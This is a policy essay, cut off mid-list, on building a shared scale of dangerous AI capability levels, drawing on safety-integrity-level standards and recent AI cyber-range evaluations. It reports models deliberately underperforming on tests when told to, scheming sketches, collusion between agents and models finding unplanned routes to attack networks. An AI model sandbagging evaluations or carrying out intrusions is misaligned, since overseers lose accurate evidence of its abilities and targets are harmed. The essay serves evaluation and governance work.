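A precursor is most informative while few models have it, and it loses its value as models improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded in August that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network was no longer confined to a few closed models. At the start of the year, this ability would have been a useful warning that a model might soon be able to attack well-defended networks. By December, it did little to distinguish leading models from each other.

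The formula also shows why zones are appealing. If 80% of models have an early precursor, 40% a middle one and 10% a late one, finding the early precursor raises the probability of H to 2.5%, the middle one to 5% and the late one to 20%. The late precursor gives the strongest warning but leaves the least time to act.

A longer list doesn't necessarily give a stronger warning. If two precursors appear in the same 20% of models, finding both is no more informative than finding one. Such overlap is likely in practice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' success on capture-the-flag tasks correlated strongly with their general reasoning ability.

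### If the thief has a drill

The calculation assumes that P is necessary, which is often doubtful. The thief in Pistillo and Stix's example needs locksmithing only if there is no drill. If a quarter of the models with H lack P, the probabilities change as follows.

| Assumption | Chance of H if the model has P | Chance of H if it lacks P |
|---|---|---|
| P is necessary, and 20% of models have it | 10% | 0% |
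| P is necessary, and every model has it | 2% | No such model |
| 20% have P, but a quarter of models with H do without it | 7.5% | About 0.6% |

In the last row, the absence of P reduces the risk to about a third of the original 2%, not to zero, as the list implied. This error is more serious than a false alarm because it might lead a company to decide that a model needs no extra safeguards.

What an AI model can do may depend on the software tools it is given. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes how the institute improved one model's instructions and tools. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself was unchanged. A company that tests a model with poor tools may therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks a precursory capability.

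Time and money can have the same effect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another study by the institute, tested seven models under different limits on how much text they could process. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. This required no special skill from the person running the model.

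Human help can also replace an ability the model lacks. Liu and colleagues distinguish "uplift", where a model assists a human attacker, from "autonomy", where it carries out the attack itself. They assess uplift with capture-the-flag tasks, since a person can supply the plan that connects the individual skills. They assess autonomy by testing whole attacks. A list has to specify which of the two it means. In biology, for example, a model working alone would need some way to do laboratory work, but a model advising a person would not. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet.

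Several models might also divide the work, so that no single model has every ability on the list. Liu and colleagues identify collusion between AI agents as a risk area, but a taxonomy that classifies one model at a time would miss it.

Drafters could avoid some of these problems by describing what a model achieves instead of how. "Gets through the vault door" covers both picking the lock and drilling through it. But a thief who can get through the door has almost reached the money, so this precursor gives little warning. The earlier and more specific an ability is, the more likely someone can succeed without it. Careful wording can trade some certainty for more warning time, or the reverse, but probably can't give drafters plenty of both.

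### The partial lists of 2024

By 2024, companies had broken down some of their capability thresholds. Pistillo and Stix compared what three of them listed under autonomy, roughly the ability to operate and survive without human help. Anthropic listed eight items, including navigating computer systems, carrying out coherent strategies, exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. OpenAI listed seven, including problem solving, understanding programming and improving itself. Google DeepMind listed only two, acquiring resources and sustaining extra copies of itself.

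All three companies included acquiring resources. Otherwise the lists differ in their level of detail and in what counts as a precursor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, treated self-replication as a step towards autonomy, whereas the AI Security Institute's trends report separates it from "precursors", which it defines as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities. The drafters of a shared taxonomy would have to decide whether self-replication counts as a precursor. Pistillo and Stix also objected that the companies' items were not necessarily causally linked, so a model might acquire one without needing another.

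Leading models now have several of these abilities. By mid-2025 the best ones could complete over 40% of the institute's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, so understanding programming no longer distinguishes between them. The 2026 cyber tests showed that models could navigate computer networks, exploit vulnerabilities and carry out long plans.

Deliberately underperforming on tests, a late item in the scheming sketch, is also widespread, at least in one sense. The institute found that models could do this when told to, including openly available models several generations behind the leaders. As of December 2025, it had not detected any model doing so on its own initiative. Because every item in the sketch describes something a model *can* do, a model that can deceive its testers but has no inclination to would still reach a high zone, and the taxonomy would not distinguish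 it from a model that has that inclination.

### Decompositions that someone has measured

The AI Security Institute has gone further than the 2024 lists by scoring models on each part of a dangerous capability. In biology, it tested them on factual knowledge, writing laboratory protocols, designing DNA and troubleshooting experiments. By late 2025, every leading model it tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models could also find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the design, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

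The institute found the same pattern in cyber-attacks at the time. Models were solving difficult individual tasks but usually failed at attacks with several stages. Liu and colleagues, who finished testing in January 2026, likewise found that models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't correct their mistakes. The ability to link steps and recover from errors was rare, which by the formula above made it a more informative precursor than most of the technical skills specialists would think to list.

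It did not stay rare for long. The institute's cyber ranges give the most detailed record of a capability developing in stages.

| Cyber range | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: corporate network, 32 steps | Models released up to February 2026 | Best single run completed 22 steps |
| | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| | May 2026 | A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 |
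| Cooling Tower: industrial control system, 7 steps | Models released up to February 2026 | Best single run completed 3 steps |
| | May 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy: hardened corporate network, no planned route | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts |

On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps with the 10-million-token limit, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Partial scores from testing every new model would have given about twenty months' warning before Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026. This is good evidence for measuring precursors, but most of the progress came at the end. The best earlier run, which completed 22 steps, came only about two months before the first full completion.

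The steps also varied in how long they would take. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The model had therefore completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in human time. A taxonomy that assigned zones by counting steps would have placed the model too close to the end of the attack.

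The time a task takes people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI. The AI Security Institute's May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Experts who order precursors by their own sense of difficulty may therefore get the order wrong for models.

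A test whose steps must be completed in order can also hide what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but got stuck on its ordinary computing sections. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the model can attack industrial equipment. To find out whether a model has a late precursor, drafters need a test that starts at that step as well as one that starts at the beginning.

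### Routes that the designers did not plan

The designers of The Last Ones planted a sequence of weaknesses for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no such sequence. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models found attack paths that the designers had not intentionally placed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin reports that the two newer models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

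The "but for" test relies on experts to think of every alternative route and find that none works. The experts who built Zero Energy spent five months designing and securing it, and the models still found ways through. This result doesn't show that any particular precursor is unnecessary, since nobody had listed precursors for the models to bypass. But it would be unwise to treat an ability as indispensable only because a committee could not think of a way to do without it.

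The ranges also leave out the first part of a real attack, breaking in from outside, because the AI Security Institute starts the attacker with access to the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that in Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. The safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use were off, and no security team was responding to the attack. The results are strong evidence that a model can take over a network from a foothold inside it. A taxonomy should list gaining the foothold as a separate ability, with its own test.

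### Warning without a necessity claim

Early warning is also possible without proving that an ability is indispensable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which a company promises "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". An alert means that a model may reach a dangerous level before the company next tests it. The company measures progress towards the dangerous capability itself, much as the AI Security Institute did by counting completed steps.

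An alert threshold still works if a model takes an unexpected route, provided the test allows one. But it gives little information about models that score zero, which is where early precursors would be useful. A standard could reasonably include both, with precursors for the distant zones and partial scores for the near ones. It would present the precursors as warning signs and would not let a company treat the absence of one as proof of safety.

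Either approach has to specify when a model counts as having a capability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten. A company that required success in most attempts would have recorded that the model lacked the capability. But if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

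## Defining levels that different assessors apply in the same way

A shared list needs levels defined so that two companies that see the same test result reach the same conclusion about a model. Several hazardous industries use the four safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Each level specifies how reliably a safety function must work.

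### The four safety integrity levels

A safety function responds to a dangerous condition, for example by closing a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains how engineers work out the level it needs. They estimate how often the accident would happen without the function, and decide how often they could tolerate it. The ratio of these rates is the highest acceptable probability that the function fails when the plant needs it:

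probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate / accident rate without the function

Suppose that the pressure rises dangerously once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and would burst the vessel each time if nothing intervened. The company can tolerate 0.001 bursts a year. The function can therefore fail on at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of demands, or one in 500. It has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which puts it in SIL 2.

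| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often or continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

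Each band covers a factor of ten, so assessors can make different estimates and still assign the same level. With the same tolerable rate, an engineer who expects 0.2 demands a year and one who expects 0.9 both arrive at SIL 2. They would assign different levels only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of a boundary, such as 0.09 and 0.11.

The standard does not set the tolerable rate. Brown lists what companies should consider, including regulators' guidelines, expert advice and the views of the people exposed to the hazard. A company that tolerated ten times as many bursts would need only SIL 1 for the same vessel.

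Designers also cannot claim a level based on the calculated probability of failure alone. *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), a note by the equipment maker MTL Instruments, works through the design of a pressure-relief system that has to meet SIL 2. Adding up the components' failure probabilities gives about 0.00008, which is in the SIL 4 band. But the designers can claim only SIL 2, because the failure of some single components could disable the whole function, and the standard limits the level they can claim for such a design, however reliable its parts appear to be.

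### Why the scale spread

The IEC ratified IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000, intending other committees to base industry-specific standards on it. A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how well a safety function must work, but not which technology must perform it. MTL's design combines a pressure sensor, electronic circuits and an air-driven valve, and the engineers could replace any of these without changing the required SIL.

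Committees could therefore keep the levels and rewrite the rest for their own industry. IEC 61511 applies the levels to the process industry, where companies mostly assemble safety systems from existing equipment. IEC 62061 applies them to machinery but stops at SIL 3, since machines rarely need more. European railway standards use SILs for signalling and for software on trains. The method of choosing a level can also vary. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several methods, some numerical and some not, and leaves the choice to the industry and the circumstances.

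The car industry changed the scale in ISO 26262, which has four levels, A to D. Assessors choose a level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers meet the situation, and how easily they could control the car. A fault with the worst rating on all three gets level D, and improving any one rating by a step lowers the level to C. The emphasis on control goes back to British guidelines of 1994. Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the guidelines used the driver's ability to control the car because the final outcome of a failure was considered too speculative to predict.

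Adaptation gave the same number different meanings, as Redmill found by comparing these car guidelines with IEC 61508 and a British defence standard. The level depends on the risk reduction needed in IEC 61508, on the consequence of a failure in the car guidelines, and on both consequence and probability in the defence standard. "SIL 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker names the standard. An AI company that promised safeguards for "level 3" cyber capability would also have to name the document that defines the level.

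### When nobody can measure the failure rate

Valves and relays fail partly at random, so a manufacturer can estimate their failure rate from the records of many identical parts. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, and these remain until someone corrects them. Testing could in principle give a failure rate for software, but Redmill points out that testing for long enough to justify high confidence would be impractical. For a continuously operating function, SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years.

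Because of this problem, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had introduced integrity levels as an alternative to probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to them. Since software developers could not show that their programs met those rates, the standard used the levels to prescribe development methods. SIL 1 requires sound basic engineering, with documented procedures and thorough testing. Higher levels add more demanding techniques, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

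Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, objects that nothing technical links the prescribed techniques to the failure rates. Some developers had treated using the techniques as enough evidence that their software met the rate. Bishop notes that larger programs tend to have more faults. A process that leaves 3 faults in 1,000 lines of code might leave 3,000 in a million, yet the standard recommends the same techniques for both.

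The standard's authors had reasons for keeping the numbers. According to Redmill, they thought that better testing might make the numbers usable later, and that numbers gave different industries a common reference point. Bishop also offers a partial defence. If software starts with N faults and developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, then after T hours of testing under unchanged conditions the failure rate is at most

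N / (e × T)

where e is about 2.718. For the same amount of testing, a tenfold lower failure rate requires a tenfold reduction in dangerous faults. It therefore makes sense to demand more rigorous methods at each level, even if nobody knows how many faults they remove.

Bishop tested the idea on a program of 200,000 lines, written with a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably pessimistic. But even Bishop's most optimistic estimate was 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, and SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The software was acceptable because other measures limited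 the effects of its failures.

Bishop wanted a separate term for software integrity, defined by the number or probability of dangerous faults remaining. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 introduced a separate scale, "systematic capability", but it expresses confidence that a component is sufficiently free of design mistakes and does not count them. An AI standard could run into the same difficulty if its committee could not measure a capability. The committee might then define the level by the evaluations a company must run, and companies might present having run them as evidence of what the model can do.

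### What the standards allow for machine learning

Machine learning makes the problem harder, because developers train a model on data instead of writing it to a detailed specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the standard's techniques do not work for "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing might work in theory, but specialists disagree about whether to rely on it for safety.

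ISO and IEC published guidance on the subject in 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469, which contains no binding requirements. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it. The report notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright, and suggests sorting AI components into three classes:

- Class I covers components that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards.
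- Class II covers those that existing standards only partly address, but for which engineers can identify additional methods.
- Class III covers those for which no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

One system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network might be in Class I, while the trained network is in Class II or III. The report also covers how a system uses the AI. Even a Class III component is acceptable if engineers isolate it so that it cannot affect a safety function.

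Ladkin criticises the report for assuming a particular design, in which an ordinary algorithm consults a trained model and produces something like a prediction. In NASA's experimental F-15, by contrast, the neural network helped generate commands for the aircraft's controls. SILs avoided this kind of problem by not specifying a technology.

The classes also depend on what engineers know. An unchanged component could move from Class III to Class II because someone had found a way to verify it. This is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a component, but a capability level should change only when the model's abilities do.

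ISO and IEC are now working on a specification that sets requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part covering both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI. A third part, with examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Both parts are about whether AI can do a safety job reliably, and neither would help a company classify what a model could do for an attacker.

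### Two scales for the same gas

Two scales for one hazard can coexist for a long time. Engineers in most countries divide places with explosive gas into three zones. The United States has an older system with two divisions, and its National Electrical Code added the zones as an alternative in 1996.

| How often explosive gas is present | International zone | US division |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, frequently or for long periods | Zone 0 | Division 1 |
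| Occasionally in normal operation | Zone 1 | Division 1 |
| Rarely, and then only briefly | Zone 2 | Division 2 |

Both scales describe how often gas is present, so engineers can convert between them, though conversion works better in one direction than the other. Equipment approved for Zone 0 is safe enough for Division 1, but equipment approved only for Zone 1 may not be, because Division 1 includes places where gas is always present. The partial overlap is a nuisance for manufacturers that want to sell under both systems, but both remain usable.

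Two AI scales could coexist in the same way if they measured the same thing. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds measure different things, so converting one into the other requires assumptions about the attackers. Agreeing on what to measure is therefore more urgent than agreeing on where to put the boundaries between levels.

### What keeps a scale stable

SILs and gas zones have lasted for decades. Both measure a quantity that assessors can at least estimate, have few levels, and attach a consequence to each level.

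The quantity used to define a level also has to track the hazard. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it as an imperfect proxy for risk. A threshold based on computing power could miss a small but dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter. It considers direct estimates of risk the most relevant measure but hard to make without historical data, and sees capability thresholds as a compromise.

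Assessors disagree less often when there are fewer levels. Suppose that two assessors' estimates always differ by a factor of two, and that their estimates fall evenly along a scale where each level covers a factor of ten. They will choose different levels about 30% of the time. If each of four levels is split in half to make eight, they will do so about 60% of the time. Germany had an earlier scheme with eight classes, which the four SILs were replacing by 2002, according to MTL Instruments. Laboratory biosafety also has four levels, and driving automation has six.

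People have more reason to care about the boundaries between levels when each level has consequences. In the European Union, equipment for Zone 0 normally has to stay safe even with two independent faults, while equipment for Zone 2 has to be safe only in normal operation. Under Pistillo's proposal, however, two companies could agree that a model is at level 3 and still respond quite differently.

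A standard could still attach some consequences to each level without choosing the safeguards. Under IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines whether the assessor must be an independent person, department or organisation. An AI standard could similarly require assessors to be more independent at higher levels.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which companies use to decide when a model needs closer attention, from the thresholds they use to decide whether it is safe enough to release with its safeguards. A shared scale could cover the enabling thresholds and leave release decisions to the companies.

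AI has no obvious equivalent of a failure rate. Four units are plausible, and none meets all the conditions.

| Unit | Can assessors measure it? | Does it allow a few clear levels? | Does each level suggest a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift to a novice | Yes for single steps, but not for a whole attack | Yes, if a committee gives "significant" a number | Yes |
| Task success rate | Yes, on an agreed set of tasks | Yes, until models solve every task | Only if the tasks resemble real attacks |
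| Length of task completed | Yes, if people have timed the tasks | Yes | Not by itself |
| Expert judgement | Only indirectly, by checking whether experts agree | Yes | Yes |

### Uplift to a novice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that Forum members' policies had converged on much the same biological threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The extra ability a person gains by using a model is called uplift.

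The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous. A committee could quantify it, as with risk reduction, by dividing the success rate of people who use the model by the success rate of people who don't. It could then define levels at factors of, say, 2, 5 and 10. The AI Security Institute's virus-recovery study suggests that researchers can measure something like this ratio for individual steps.

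A model's measured uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In May 2025, OpenAI's policy compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's with online resources from 2023, and Amazon's with whatever else was publicly available. Suppose that 2% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with the 2021 tools, 4% with the 2023 resources, 16% with everything available today and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is then a factor of 10, 5 or 1.25, respectively.

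A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises novices' success rate by 20% over the one before, none comes near a threshold set at doubling the rate, but together they raise it about sixfold. A fixed baseline would reveal this increase, but the Forum worries that such a baseline could become outdated and put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

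A fixed baseline seems better for a shared scale. A model's level should not fall because a competitor has released something similar. Companies could still take competitors into account when they choose their safeguards. A fixed baseline would be difficult to maintain in practice, because researchers would have to keep recreating the conditions of an earlier year even though most of their volunteers are used to working with AI.

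The policies also set thresholds for different kinds of users. Anthropic's threshold was for someone with a basic scientific background, funding and up to a year of work, while Microsoft had separate thresholds for low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert users. A standard would have to specify the user's skills, funding and time. Researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they can measure uplift only on harmless substitutes or separate steps. The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to build one, because an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory.

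### Success rate and task length

A task success rate is the closest equivalent to the probability of failure on demand, and companies can measure it without recruiting volunteers. But the test designer chooses a model's tasks, while the plant determines the demands on a safety function. A 30% success rate on a well-defended network indicates much greater ability than the same rate on an easy one. The standard would therefore have to specify the tasks, the tools a model may use and the amount of text it may process.

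The scale also cannot separate models that solve every task. On the AI Security Institute's hardened network, for example, a stronger model could no longer score higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. A committee could add harder tasks, but a score of 60% on the new set would not be comparable with 60% on the old one.

Measuring the length of tasks avoids this ceiling. METR has people with relevant skills complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A committee could set levels at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, so that each band spans a factor of ten, as a SIL band does. If the length of task that models could complete doubled every six months, they would take about 20 months to cross each band, and the boundaries could stay where they were.

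This scale also needs an agreed success rate, because a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time might manage only two-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Tests for the upper levels would be expensive to build, because a single task could take an expert months. The time a task takes a human also doesn't consistently match its difficulty for AI, as the institute's cyber tests showed. Nor is it a good measure of danger, since breaking into a hospital network and writing a tax program might both take a person ten hours. Task length could work as a unit for cyber-attacks or AI research if the committee chose the tasks from that field, but it is poorly suited to a model that gives advice to a novice.

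### Expert judgement in smaller questions

Companies currently use expert judgement to combine such measurements. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering several evaluations together, because a single result is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the biological threshold. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. Two panels could therefore reach different conclusions from the same results without either making an obvious mistake.

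The expected-harm calculation by Anterola and colleagues would give a common unit for different kinds of capability, but someone still has to estimate its inputs. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such estimates for AI usually come from experts, whereas nuclear engineers can often use records of component failures.

In the car industry, assessors using ISO 26262 use their judgement to rate severity, exposure and controllability separately. A table in the standard then converts the ratings into a level, such as C or D, so assessors do not choose the level directly. They can still disagree about whether a typical driver could control the car, but they can tell which rating they disagree about.

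An AI standard could do the same for biology. The Forum has identified stages at which a model might help, including planning, acquiring materials, designing a weapon and releasing it. Assessors could rate how much a model helps a person with a stated background at each stage, compared with a fixed baseline. A published table would then convert those ratings into a level. The table would reflect the committee's judgement about which combinations of ratings are dangerous, which might be wrong. But every company would use the same table, and a panel that reached an unusual result would have to show which of its ratings caused it.

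## Choosing the body that writes the standard

A table that converts ratings into levels reflects the judgement of the people who wrote it, so companies and governments need a reason to trust them. Pistillo suggests several bodies that could write it, including ISO and IEC, national bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Frontier Model Forum. These bodies differ in how fast they work, what they know about the most capable models, whose agreement they need, and how much of their work outsiders can see.

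### ISO and IEC

A full ISO standard normally passes through five stages before publication:

1. **Proposal.** National bodies vote for up to 12 weeks on whether to start the project. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes a draft.
3. **Committee.** National bodies comment on the draft for at least 8 weeks, and again if they remain far apart.
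4. **Enquiry.** All national members can vote and comment for 12 weeks.
5. **Approval.** Members vote yes or no on the final text for 8 weeks. A committee can skip this stage if the enquiry vote succeeded.

Pistillo notes that ISO usually needs three years to produce a standard. The votes and the comment period add up to about 40 weeks of that, and drafting and answering comments take up most of the rest.

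At the enquiry stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In 2007 national bodies voted on OOXML, the file format that Microsoft uses for Office documents. It met neither condition, as 53% of the active members approved it and 26% of all votes were against. After revisions, it passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against.

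Each country has one vote, however large its AI industry, so the American vote counts the same as China's or Norway's. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no vote and would have to persuade the American national body.

ISO and IEC also publish two kinds of document that need less agreement. A technical specification covers a subject that is still developing, and needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need, and needs approval from only a simple majority of those members. It can record an agreement reached by a working group or by an organisation outside ISO. A PAS lasts three years and can be extended once, by up to three more. The committee must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

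In 2019, ISO published a publicly available specification (PAS) on hazards that arise when a car's driver-assistance system works as designed but incorrectly identifies what is on the road, such as a shadow detected as an obstacle by a camera. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022. Engineers had a common text for those three years, and the committee could learn from its use. An AI capability scale would also suit being published first as a PAS, since its first version would probably put some levels in the wrong place.

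The committees that would do this work have a mixed record. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, first met in April 2018. It published its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and later started an amendment to cover generative AI. It published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, in December 2023 and added guidance on assessing how AI systems affect people in 2025. These documents help companies that buy or build ordinary AI systems, but none of them defines levels of dangerous capability. Agreeing on those levels is surely harder than agreeing on vocabulary, which took the committee four years.

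JTC 21, the European committee run by CEN and CENELEC, missed its deadline for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the first draft reached public enquiry only that October. In November the Commission proposed delaying some of the rules by up to sixteen months, largely because the standards were not ready. Legislators who make a duty depend on a standard that has not been written risk a similar delay.

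The best argument for ISO and IEC is that other countries already accept their standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. China takes part in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, alongside the United States and European countries. China would be much more likely to accept a capability level defined there than one written in California.

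These committees lack direct knowledge of the models. The people who have watched an unreleased model break into a test network mostly work for AI companies or government testing institutes, and few can share the details with delegates from forty countries.

### An industry body

AI companies could write a first version faster, because they have the test results and need to persuade fewer people. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its threshold papers already describe where members' policies agree. But the Forum cannot make a member use a common definition.

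On 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working on a standards body with its two main rivals, Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 23 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. OpenAI also wanted the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

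金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea of a new body to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led organisation modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that this plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

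On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight on a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group was still considering candidates for the top jobs, some of whom had not yet been approached, and had not settled how membership would work. The companies had not said how the authority would handle enforcement.

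The planned authority would write rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for outside auditors. It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. 李 reports that it would also set the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. Those criteria would amount to a capability threshold, so the authority might write part of Pistillo's taxonomy even without intending to.

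The comparison with FINRA leaves out the government backing that makes FINRA effective. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. American law also requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot leave over a rule they dislike and keep trading. An AI company could leave the planned authority unless a law or a large customer required membership.

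Stan reports criticism of self-regulation that month from Bill Gates and from Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. That is a fair criticism of a second industry body, three years after the first. Still, setting a shared definition takes much less power than setting a shared rule. Three companies that built most of the leading models could agree on what "level 3" means, publish the definition and start reporting results against it without any enforcement.

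### A government body

Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models before release. Some members of the companies' working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up, according to 李, and have not decided how the new authority would divide the work with it.

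Public institutes can see test results that competing companies are reluctant to show each other. Unlike an international committee, they can also work with classified information about biological and nuclear weapons. This access matters most for the highest capability levels, where the experts best able to judge which steps are hard are often not allowed to explain why.

A government can also set a deadline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months, from the first meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants. But the code lets each company define its own risk tiers, so the drafters avoided the disagreement that would probably have taken longest to settle.

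#### The common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have the government define the tiers itself. It calls for a "common hazard scale" covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. NIST would write the scale with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards match its level. The document lists no author, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has.

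The scale would go further than Pistillo's taxonomy by attaching required safeguards to each level. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which its staff can weigh. Six months seems long enough to write levels for AI but very short for finding a measure as dependable as weight.

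#### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, who released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
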